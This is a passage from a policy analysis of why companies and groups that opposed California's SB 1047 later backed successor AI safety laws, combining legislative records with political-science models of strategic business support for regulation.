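# What turns opponents of AI safety laws into supporters

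## What counts as changing sides, and which records show it?

AI safety laws of the kind American states began debating in 2024 require developers of the most capable AI models to assess, disclose or limit the risk that those models will cause a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty attack. Technology companies, trade associations and some academics fought the first prominent bill, California's SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have approved laws on the same subject, and some organisations that fought SB 1047 have backed one or more of its successors. Anyone drafting the next bill has a practical reason to ask whether these organisations changed position because legislators rewrote the bills or for some other reason.

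OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a puzzling case. In August 2025, the California legislature was working on SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asking the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements once they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reported that on 21 August 2026 the company asked California to make SB 53 stricter by extending it to models still in training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against the same law a year earlier. Three weeks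 after OpenAI's request, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported".

The official lists of supporters and opponents do not show whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Two lists survive from the week of the final votes, and OpenAI is on neither. Its 2025 letter does not name any bill. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* described the company as signalling opposition without naming SB 53, while *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), an inventory by a critic of the companies, listed OpenAI as an opponent.

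In the strict sense, an organisation changes sides when it takes two dated positions, one opposing and one supporting, on the same bill or on a bill and its successor. OpenAI comes close to meeting this definition, but readers have to infer its 2025 position.

### The proposals and the legal terms

Most of the argument has been about the following proposals. The dates come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS. Lehane is the source for September 2026.

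- EU AI Act: the European Union enacted it in June 2024; a voluntary code of practice followed in 2025.
- SB 1047 (California): Senator Scott Wiener's first bill; Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- SB 53 (California): Wiener's second bill; Newsom signed it in September 2025.
- RAISE Act (New York): the legislature passed it in June 2025; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December.
- SB 315 (Illinois): the state had approved it by June 2026.
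- S. 2630 (Massachusetts): still at an early stage in June 2026.
- SB 813 (California), on private assessors of AI risk: the legislature had sent it towards Newsom by 9 September 2026.
- Federal drafts: Congress dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025; several safety proposals were taking shape there by September 2026.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators often identify these models by the computing power used to train them. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, and SB 53 puts most of its duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models.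 CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all of them included a duty or commitment to have a safety framework.

Liability is legal responsibility to pay damages or penalties for harm or for breaking a duty. A safe harbour protects a company from some of that liability if it meets stated conditions. Lehane's 2025 proposal would have worked much like one, since a company could have satisfied California's requirements by signing somebody else's framework. Preemption occurs when the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. SB 53 preempts local rules on frontier models, and the ban that Congress dropped would have preempted state laws.

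### How a bill moves, and where positions enter

A state bill normally starts in one chamber of the legislature, where committees examine it and can change its text before the whole chamber votes. The other chamber then does the same. If it changes the text, the first chamber must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor to be signed or vetoed.

A bill's text can change a great deal as it moves through the legislature, so a quoted vote or letter is incomplete without the version it concerned. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions of that bill between March and August 2024. The Senate voted 32 to 1 for the bill on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, before five of those versions appeared. SB 53 passed the Senate by 37 to 0 in May 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). In September, the Senate accepted the Assembly's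 changes to it by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows.

Organisations can file a position on a bill as it passes through committee. These positions range roughly from "oppose" through "oppose unless amended", "neutral" and "support if amended" to "support". An organisation that files "support if amended" is offering to back the bill in return for changes, whereas one that files "oppose unless amended" is usually offering only to drop its opposition. Some filings, such as "concerns", fall outside this scale. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* reports that on SB 1047, Google registered "oppose unless amended" and Meta registered only "concerns".

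A group can move on the ladder and still be far from changing sides. In August 2024 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that it strongly opposed SB 1047 and that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it (CalChamber, *Floor Alert*, 2024). A year later the Chamber had softened, filing "oppose unless amended" on SB 53 and thanking Wiener for his amendments, but it was still an opponent.

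### The records and their weak points

Committee analyses are a good place to start. Staff write one before each hearing, summarising the bill and the arguments, and usually list supporters and opponents at the end. These lists lag behind changes to the bill's text. SB 53 took its final form in amendments of 5 September 2025, and Assembly committee staff warned in their analysis for 11 September that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

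The Senate's list, which staff verified on 9 September, differs from the Assembly's. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, appears as a supporter in the Assembly analysis but not in the Senate's, probably because the company endorsed the bill only days before it passed. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* called it the first large AI company to do so. Only the Assembly's list includes Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, as an opponent. The Senate's staff also recorded "oppose unless amended" as plain opposition, so someone who read only their list would think the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unconditionally. Counting entries can also mislead, because the Assembly's list of supporters has separate lines for Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice, which look like one organisation.

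A committee's list of a bill's opponents sometimes restarts when the bill is rewritten. In June 2024, an unrelated environmental-review bill had its entire content replaced by its author. The Senate Judiciary Committee counted only letters that had arrived since the rewrite, and reported no timely opposition. This did not mean that many opponents had changed sides.

Letters are better evidence because they are dated and signed, and often name the version of the bill they address. A coalition letter dated 8 May, on the website of the software trade association SIIA (2024), opposes SB 1047 "as amended April 30, 2024". The Senate amended the bill again on 16 May. A letter can also become outdated during a hearing. In a transcript from the news organisation CalMatters, Wiener opens his presentation of SB 1047 by accepting the committee's changes, so every letter already on file addressed the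 earlier text.

Not every letter states a position. Anthropic (2024) put "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" at the head of its 23 July letter to an Assembly committee chair. In its 21 August letter to Newsom, which has no such label, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* treated the August letter as support. *AI companies' policy advocacy* classed it as neutral and complained that many people had read too much into it. Both readings are defensible, so a table that gives Anthropic a one-word position for August 2024 hides the disagreement. OpenAI's letters vary too. Its 2025 letter to Newsom states no position, while the letter that OpenAI (2026) sent him about SB 1119, a bill on children's use of chatbots, has "SUPPORT" in its subject line.

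Hearing transcripts can show that an organisation attended and which side it took, but they seldom show which clause it objected to. In another CalMatters transcript, state senator Thomas Umberg explained at one hearing that two main witnesses on each side get two minutes each, and everyone else may give only a name, an affiliation and a position.

Lobbying filings show spending and activity. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta had concentrated their New York spending on bills such as the RAISE Act. Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Registration alone does not show whether a company wants a bill passed, killed or rewritten. Capitol Weekly, which tracks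 California's disclosures, cautions that later amendments to the filings change the totals and that its checks can miss badly formatted entries.

Company posts and press statements are the easiest records to find, but they need the most careful reading because a company can describe its own past as it likes. Lehane's claim in 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 may be true of the law as it stands, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2025 lobbying.

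Trade associations complicate all of these records because each files one position for members who may disagree. On SB 1047, trade groups representing major AI companies opposed the bill outright, while Google and Meta filed the milder positions described above. A member can also use an association to oppose a bill less visibly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) found no public stance from Meta on SB 53, but traced its opposition to the RAISE Act through groups such as Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance. (The institute campaigns for such laws and is a registered supporter of SB 53.) Companies can also route money through associations. LAist reported from Google's disclosures that the company paid $7 million to the Computer and Communications Industry Association in a single quarter of 2024, during a fight over bills to fund journalism.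 An association's letter is therefore poor evidence of what any one member would accept, though it is good evidence of what the members could agree to sign.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on neither list for SB 53. A missing company may be indifferent, divided internally, content to let an association speak for it, or negotiating in private. Microsoft at least told KQED in 2024 that it had taken no position on SB 1047, but that statement does not explain why.

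Academics' positions are recorded differently, since they mostly sign as individuals. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California wrote against SB 1047, as CalChamber (2024) noted with approval. The University of California is a registered supporter of SB 53, but that doesn't show that the university changed sides, because the institution and the professors who signed the letter are different parties. The lists on SB 53 don't show what those professors thought of that bill.

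### Four explanations that look alike

When opposition to one bill is followed by support for the next, there are at least four possible explanations, each with a different lesson.

An opponent's position on a bill may shift because the text changed. Anthropic's conduct in the summer of 2024 is the clearest example, because the company and the bill were the same throughout the four weeks in which the wording changed. Anthropic estimated that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. But the new wording may not fully explain the shift. Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom, and a company that thinks a bill is more likely to become law has a reason to sound friendlier about it, whatever it thinks of the provisions.

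An organisation's fallback, meaning what it expects to happen if the bill before it fails, may have changed. The fallback could be no law, a stricter law, or many differing laws. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that it would rather have federal rules than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI development would continue whether or not Washington had acted. Lehane gave a similar reason for endorsing SB 813 in 2026, saying that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments but would back California's version without federal action. Organisations that reason this way may like a bill no better than before, but support it because they no longer expect anything they would like more.

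The organisation may have changed its mind about the risk or the remedy. Lehane says this happened at OpenAI, which backed four California bills in September 2026, including some it had not endorsed before. He says it reconsidered after a jump in what its models could do. Outsiders cannot check a motive directly, and an organisation looks better saying it learned something than admitting it expected to lose. The claim deserves more weight when an organisation accepts a duty it had earlier rejected in much the same wording, and has won no concession in between.

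A bill may also draw fewer opponents than an earlier one because different organisations took part. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, and in a Senate tally cited by Pluribus News, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. The Assembly's list for SB 53 has nine opponents, including conditional ones. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator among the loud critics of SB 1047. Neither is on the SB 53 list, but their absence doesn't count as changing sides, since they may have been satisfied, busy elsewhere, or confident that others would oppose the bill.

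Stated reasons help somewhat to separate these cases. Transformer observed that the industry's complaints shifted between the two California bills to match the new text. If an opponent's reasons change with every draft but its position doesn't, the clauses it complains about are probably not what keeps it opposed, and removing them will not win it over. Timing helps more, because when an organisation changes its position on one bill within a few weeks, with a known amendment in between, other causes are fairly unlikely. A change between SB 1047 and SB 53 is harder to attribute, because the bills were a year apart and the wording, the prospects for federal action and the organisations taking part all changed in that time.

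## Why would a company support a law that binds it?

A company may back a law that costs it money because it expects a more expensive outcome if the bill fails, or because it expects the law to hurt its competitors more. Political scientists developed both explanations in studies of pensions, health insurance and climate policy.

### Fear of a worse law

The Social Security Act of 1935 gave the United States national old-age insurance, funded partly by a tax on employers. Some prominent executives supported it, and scholars have since argued over whether business wanted it. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, reviewed the historical record and concluded that most employers opposed the Act and that many of the few business supporters feared the alternative would be worse. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, who advised the government on the plan, thought that about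 5% of employers favoured anything like it. In 1934 the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers told a private gathering that the government's business advisers were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in".

A company's support is strategic when it prefers the bill to what it expects if the bill fails, but would rather have no law at all. Hacker and Pierson trace such support to employers' loss of power. Before the Depression, the states controlled social policy, and their politicians feared that employers would move to another state. No state passed old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929. The Depression shifted the decision to Washington, where the threat of moving to another state no longer gave employers much power, and voters elected large majorities for reform.

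Broockman found the same pattern in the fight, thirty years later, over Medicare, government health insurance for people over 65. For *The "Problem of Preferences"* (2012), he searched the archives of the manufacturers' association and the US Chamber of Commerce for what they said before and after the November 1964 election, which gave Medicare's supporters the votes to pass it. In January 1964, a Chamber witness told Congress that the elderly did not need such help. By May 1965, he agreed that some of them had trouble paying for care, and asked for larger cash benefits instead. The manufacturers' association urged its members to back a milder Republican plan, although a January 1965 poll found them almost unanimously against Medicare in any form. Broockman attributes the shift to the election because the economy had not changed suddenly between the two sessions of Congress.

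Peter Swenson, the main critic of this reading, thinks it makes business look more hostile than it was. In *Misrepresented Interests* (2018), he argues that national associations' official positions are poor evidence of what businesses think, and that scholars wrongly dismiss real support for moderate reform. He has a point about associations, as the lists on California's AI bills showed. But the 1965 poll asked the members themselves, so it is hard to attribute the manufacturers' stance to leaders who were more hostile than their members.

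*Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015) sorts firms facing environmental regulation by whether it would leave them better or worse off, and by whether they see the pressure for it as low or high. A firm that expects to lose will oppose regulation outright while the pressure is low. Once the pressure is high, it has a reason to hedge, for instance by helping to write a version it can accept.

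### Costs that fall harder on rivals

In 2004, Colorado's voters required utilities to use more renewable energy, over the objections of the power company Xcel. Xcel then found that the rule was a much heavier burden on its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants. It gained market share, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) uses this case to introduce a general model.

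In the simplest version, two firms sell the same product, and a regulation adds *a* to firm A's cost per unit and *b* to firm B's. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Firm A's profit is then (*m* − 2*a* + *b*)² ÷ 9, where *m* stands for the size of the market. The regulation therefore raises A's profit, and gives A a financial reason to support it, only if *b* is more than twice *a*. With invented values of 12 for *m*, 1 for *a* and 3 for *b*, A's profit rises from 16 to about 18.8, while B's falls from 16 to about 5.4.

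Kennard tested the idea on a 2009 bill to cap American carbon emissions, counting a firm as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Firms were more likely to support it when more of their competitors were in coal-dependent areas, where compliance would be expensive. When rivals' expected costs were one standard deviation higher, a firm was around 70% more likely to support the bill, from a low base. A firm's own location in such an area made no statistically significant difference. These are correlations, and missing data cut the sample from 8,216 firms to 2,722 in one analysis and 531 in the other.

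Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for the federal government, made an older version of the argument in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He compared the politics of regulation to the campaign for bans on selling alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because closing the legal shops brought in customers. The essay bases this analogy on experience and doesn't test it, and Yandle called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. But the theory does explain why a company's stated reasons reveal so little, because a firm that profits from a safety rule can repeat what the safety campaigners say.

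### A decision rule

Both explanations fit into one rule. A company supports a bill when the bill's cost to it, less any advantage over rivals, is below the expected cost of the fallback. In symbols:

*C* − *A* < *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *N*

Here *C* is the cost of the bill, *A* is the advantage over rivals, *S* is the cost of a stricter law, *N* is the cost of having no law, and *p* is the chance that the stricter law passes if this bill fails.

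To use invented numbers, suppose the bill would cost a company 30, a stricter law would cost 100, and no law would cost nothing. If the bill gave the company no advantage over rivals, the company should support it once it thinks the stricter law is more than 30% likely. If the bill also brought an advantage worth 20, any chance above 10% would be enough. With an advantage above 30, the company would want the bill even if there were no chance of a stricter law.

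The absence of a law can cost companies money. When the manufacturers' association surveyed 25,000 employers in 1910, 95% favoured automatic compensation for workplace accidents, according to a historian whom Hacker and Pierson quote. Injured workers were already suing, and the lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable.

The rule also assumes that passing the mild bill removes the threat of the stricter one. If the stricter law still had a 20% chance of replacing it later, the mild bill's expected cost would rise from 30 to 44, and the percentage at which support begins would rise too. Medicare's opponents found that backing a milder plan did not remove the threat. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee in charge, added the milder Republican plan that the manufacturers had backed to the government's bill, along with a third plan for the poor. The resulting programme was far bigger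 than either side had expected.

A company's public position may also differ from the one the rule implies. At a 50% chance of the stricter law, the company in the example would gain from the bill's passage, but it might still file "oppose unless amended" in the hope of cutting the cost to 20. Broockman lists this kind of bluff among the common reasons for misstating a preference. Loyalty can have a similar effect. *Breaking Ranks*, a 2025 article on climate policy, describes "strategic opposition", in which a firm opposes a policy because of its ties to other businesses.

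### What changes the answer

In the table's first row, a company puts the chance of a stricter law at 25% and so opposes the bill. Each later row changes one thing from the first.

| What happens | Cost of the bill | Expected cost of the fallback | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 25 | Oppose |
| An amendment removes some duties | 20 | 25 | Support |
| A scandal doubles the chance of a stricter law | 30 | 50 | Support |
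| Another state passes a law with overlapping duties | 10 | 20 | Support |
| Another state passes a law with conflicting duties | 45 | 29 | Oppose |

An amendment or a scandal can turn an opponent of a bill into a supporter, but only an amendment changes the bill. If a legislator makes concessions and there is also a scandal, the legislator may credit the concessions for support that the scandal would have produced anyway.

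Another state's law can make a company more or less likely to support a bill. If the two overlap, the company already has to do work that costs 20, so this bill adds only 10 and a stricter one only 80. If they conflict, running two incompatible systems adds 15 to the cost of either bill. Neighbouring states' plans can also change how companies see a law that already binds them. Most business representatives opposed Wisconsin's unemployment insurance law, even though its drafters had tailored it to their main objections. Employers soon became enthusiastic as nearby states considered more expensive schemes.

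Companies can also try to make the stricter law less likely by regulating themselves. If a voluntary code cut the chance from 40% to 20%, a company that would have supported the bill at 30 would go back to opposing it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017; journal version 2019) tested whether such codes work by telling voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measuring how much regulation each group wanted. Fairly modest programmes reduced the demand for strict rules in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

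The effect on the public may be weaker than that. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that a repeat of the experiment found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on the experimental set-up, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100. These results leave open how officials and activists respond, and they have more direct influence over whether a bill advances.

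### What a concession costs the bill's author

A bill's sponsor must also keep its existing supporters. Suppose a safety group's values mirror the company's costs, so that the bill is worth 30 to the group, the stricter law 100 and no law nothing. The group should back the bill only while it thinks the stricter law is less than 30% likely. Above 30%, it does better by holding out. If the group and the company agree about the odds, no bill can satisfy both. A scandal that makes the stricter law likely enough for the company to accept the bill will also lead the group to ask for more.

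The two sides can agree because they rarely value every clause equally. Suppose a reporting duty costs the company 10 but is worth only 2 to the group. Without it, the bill costs the company 20 and is still worth 28 to the group, so at a 25% chance of the stricter law both should support it. Agreement may also be possible because the two sides estimate the odds differently, or because the group will accept a weaker law to get some protection soon. A bill's author who removes whichever clauses opponents complain about most loudly may give up the ones supporters care about most.

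Concessions can drive away business supporters too. In the two-firm example above, suppose an exemption halves B's added cost from 3 to 1.5. A's profit then falls to about 14.7, less than it earned with no regulation, so A becomes an opponent. Kennard proves that relief for the high-cost firm can weaken regulation overall even where the low-cost firm still supports it, because the low-cost firm has less reason to lobby for it.

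A bill can also pass after concessions and achieve very little. In the 1920s, American campaigners for old-age pensions got laws through a few states by letting each county decide whether to take part. According to Hacker and Pierson, six states had pension laws by 1929, but only about 1,000 people nationwide were receiving a pension.

### Academics have different stakes

None of these studies looked at academics, so applying the rule to them is guesswork. Most professors would never have to comply with a law on frontier developers, but they could indirectly lose the freedom to study and modify powerful models, access to open models (those anyone can download), and funding from companies or governments. A researcher who depends on open models might oppose a bill that would make developers stop releasing them, even if the bill would cost a large company very little. An exemption or a public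 research fund could change that researcher's position.

Concessions are less likely to win over opponents who object on professional grounds. A computer scientist who thinks that a bill rests on a mistaken account of the risk has no reason to endorse it just because its fines are reduced. New evidence might change their mind, and so might a bill designed to gather information without presupposing that the danger is real. Strategic support is probably rarer among individual academics than among companies, because one signature seldom wins a concession and colleagues may think less of someone who signs a letter without believing it. A university that depends on grants and company partnerships is in a situation closer to a company's.

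### Telling strategic support from a change of view

Broockman advises comparing what an organisation says in different circumstances, either over time, as with the business groups before and after the 1964 election, or between audiences. Mills told groups with many elderly voters that Medicare was necessary, but in speeches to chambers of commerce he avoided the subject or distanced himself from it. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to compare its letters to a governor with its lobbying in other states and the positions of associations it pays for.

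Another clue is what an organisation compares a bill with when it explains its support. In February 1965 an official of the manufacturers' association wrote to the sponsor of the milder health plan and named five features that industry could strongly support. Swenson read the letter as a sign that business interests had shifted. Broockman points out that all five were advantages over the government's bill, and none was a reason to prefer the plan to no programme. Likewise, a company that says a bill is better than a patchwork of state laws has not said that it wants regulation.

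The best evidence of whether a company sincerely supports a law is how it acts after the political threat has gone. In 1939, four years after the Social Security Act passed, only 17.3% of executives in a *Fortune* survey wanted to repeal it, though most wanted to change it. After the Second World War, the Chamber of Commerce proposed extending pensions to all elderly people, but its plan would also have abolished the programme's reserve fund and provided only a minimum benefit. Hacker and Pierson argue that the plan would have hobbled the programme, and that the Chamber proposed it when it saw a political opening. They take this as a sign that the Chamber's earlier acceptance of the programme had been partly strategic. Nobody can yet apply this test to OpenAI's change of position on SB 53, because the pressure for stricter AI laws has not gone away.

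A company can sincerely support a safety law for years without having changed its mind about the danger, because complying with the law can create a financial interest in keeping it. Many employers redesigned their private pensions around Social Security, and later favoured higher public benefits because these reduced what their own plans had to pay. An AI company that has already paid for a compliance department may likewise defend a safety law, particularly if new competitors would have to build one from nothing. Support is stronger evidence of a changed view when the law requires something the company does not already do, gives it no advantage over rivals, and is not an alternative to a stricter proposal.

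## Does softening liability win opponents over?

Opponents of SB 1047 complained about its penalties from the start, and Senator Wiener softened the penalties in August 2024. Of the large companies and associations that had criticised the bill, only Anthropic moved visibly towards supporting it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the California Chamber of Commerce and several investors continued to oppose it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it for reasons that had little to do with liability. In 2026 an Illinois senator proposed a bill far more generous to developers, which would have shielded them from most lawsuits over AI catastrophes. OpenAI backed the bill and then disowned the shield, Anthropic opposed the bill, and it never left committee.

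### What SB 1047 required and who could sue

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), the final version would have required developers to publish and follow a written safety protocol, build a way to shut down models under their control, and take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a catastrophe. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor and file a statement of compliance every year. A catastrophe meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, for instance from a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.

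The version before legislators in July 2024 gave the state much more say over what went into a protocol. It called for enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and it would have required developers to consider guidance that state agencies had yet to write. A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology would have overseen much of this. The Division's tasks included reviewing developers' annual certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and amendments described by California Assembly staff would have let it update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

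The attorney general could have sued for large penalties before a model had harmed anyone, arguing that the developer's precautions fell short. Anthropic called this pre-harm enforcement. Under liability after a catastrophe, a court decides whether the developer's carelessness contributed to damage that has already happened. People on each side often called both "liability", but a company may fear one far more than the other. A developer that trusts its own precautions has little reason to expect a lawsuit over a catastrophe, but it could still clash with an official who prefers different precautions.

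### The August amendments

On 23 July Anthropic sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a detailed list of the changes it wanted. The committee passed an amended bill in mid-August, and Anthropic reviewed the amended version in a letter to Newsom on 21 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with what it got.

| Provision | Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the amendments |
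|---|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm | Only for lacking or ignoring a protocol, for false statements, or for an imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek injunctions |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Gone, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Perjury | Remove it | Civil penalties only |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Count the quality of the protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
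| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Remove them | Still there |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Extend it from 72 hours to 15 days | Still too short for Anthropic |
| Whistleblower protections | Narrow them | Still too broad for Anthropic |

Anthropic cared most about enforcement before any harm occurred. Under the amended bill, the state could no longer sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any harm, and it could seek civil penalties only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked, citing its own experience. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting a safety policy, yet the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. The attorney general kept one way of acting early, the injunction, a court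 order to do or stop doing something. Anthropic thought this could lead to overreach.

CalChamber objected to the new division and the criminal penalties before Anthropic did. In April, CalChamber (2024) complained about the division's "ambiguous and ambitious purview" and about "excessively harsh penalties", including possible criminal liability. Anthropic similarly warned in July that a division with such wide latitude might follow a political agenda and hurt start-ups. Wiener conceded both points. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the new text abolished the division and left only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities. Some of the division's powers went to the Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for the private auditors. Anthropic thought this would probably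 work but found the wording ambiguous.

Anthropic, the one company that changed its position, proposed a larger role for the courts after a catastrophe in return for weaker enforcement before any harm. A developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster, even if somebody else had carried out the attack. Anthropic wrote that courts would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent them. It argued that AI developers are in a different position because they can train a model to refuse. The amended bill tied a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, and Anthropic listed this among the bill's main benefits.

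### Who moved and who did not

In July, Anthropic had promised its support only if legislators made every change on its list. It got about half of them and still concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It told Newsom that the amended bill would put a "feasible compliance burden" on companies like itself and that its fears for innovation had greatly eased. Anthropic also had less to lose than some of its rivals because it already followed the kind of policy the bill required. It complained that some companies had no such policy or had been vague about theirs. The previous section's two-firm model suggests that a company in this position would find the bill easier to accept. Anthropic said openly that it wanted the whole industry to face the same incentives.

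The Chamber of Commerce is a clearer test of whether softer penalties win over opponents. It had objected to the division and to criminal liability, but the coalition it led kept opposing the bill after Wiener removed both. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* named the Chamber among the organisations that urged Newsom to veto it. If these provisions had been its main objections, the Chamber should at least have softened its position.

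Several Democratic members of Congress from California also stayed opposed, although they welcomed the changes. They had written to Newsom with their concerns on 15 August. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but that there were still "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill", an objection that legislators could not have met by cutting a fine.

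After the bill was amended, OpenAI wrote a letter opposing it. In his reply of 21 August, preserved on Longterm Wiki, Wiener said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He answered two general arguments, that Congress should regulate AI and that companies would leave California. He said moving headquarters would not help, because the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state. Wiener had an interest in making OpenAI's case look weak, but both arguments would have applied equally to a bill with much smaller penalties.

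Other opponents did object to liability, but seldom to liability alone. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, OpenAI, Meta, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz argued that the thresholds and liability provisions could stifle innovation and burden smaller developers, and that the law should address misuse instead of regulating models. Pluribus News reported that Google and Meta criticised the bill but said they supported reasonable regulation. Chamber of Progress said the bill rested on "science fiction fantasies". An Andreessen Horowitz partner had warned in June about the precedent it would set for other states. Academics and developers of open models also complained about its scope.

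Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in the Senate's tally. A lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that investors had mobilised a network of AI companies and made the opposition look larger than it was among the public. The tally can't confirm or refute this, because it counts a start-up that signs at its investor's request the same as Google. It does show that the concessions had not visibly led large numbers of opponents to drop their opposition. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, gave the bill a lukewarm endorsement, but he had not been among its prominent opponents.

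The amendments may have helped more with legislators, whose votes Wiener was partly seeking. The Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day.

Softening a bill's penalties can lose the support of its own sponsor, as happened with another California bill that summer. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill would have fined social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. The Senate Appropriations Committee advanced it with amendments that closely followed Meta's recommendations, cutting the fines and raising the legal threshold for imposing them. Lowenthal said the amendments had "completely changed" the bill's purpose, and he shelved it.

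### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom called SB 1047 "well-intentioned" when he vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly to its scope. He wrote that the bill did not account for whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large model. He also warned that smaller models, which the bill did not cover, might prove just as dangerous. Softer penalties would not have addressed either objection. According to Kohler and Klaus, he endorsed the bill's safety aims, announced a new effort to design safeguards and promised to keep working with the legislature.

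A governor's veto message may leave out some of the reasons for the veto. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an intense industry campaign against a bill that could have set a national standard in practice. Newsom noted in his message that most of the world's leading AI companies were in his state. Before the veto, the head of Chamber of Progress had predicted it, saying Newsom regarded the technology industry as a "crown jewel" of California's economy. If that was the real reason, Wiener would have needed to end the industry's opposition altogether, and a few concessions on penalties were unlikely to do that.

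### Illinois and the offer of a shield

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in Illinois on 4 February 2026. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill took the opposite approach to SB 1047 by offering developers protection from lawsuits if they met certain conditions.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at the time of release. It could redact trade secrets and other sensitive material from both documents. It could skip these steps if it expected the model's risks not to differ materially from those of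 a model it had already evaluated.

A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Oddly, if a developer carelessly released a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon, victims could still have sued for negligence if the weapon killed or seriously injured 50 people, but the shield would have stopped them if it killed or seriously injured 100.

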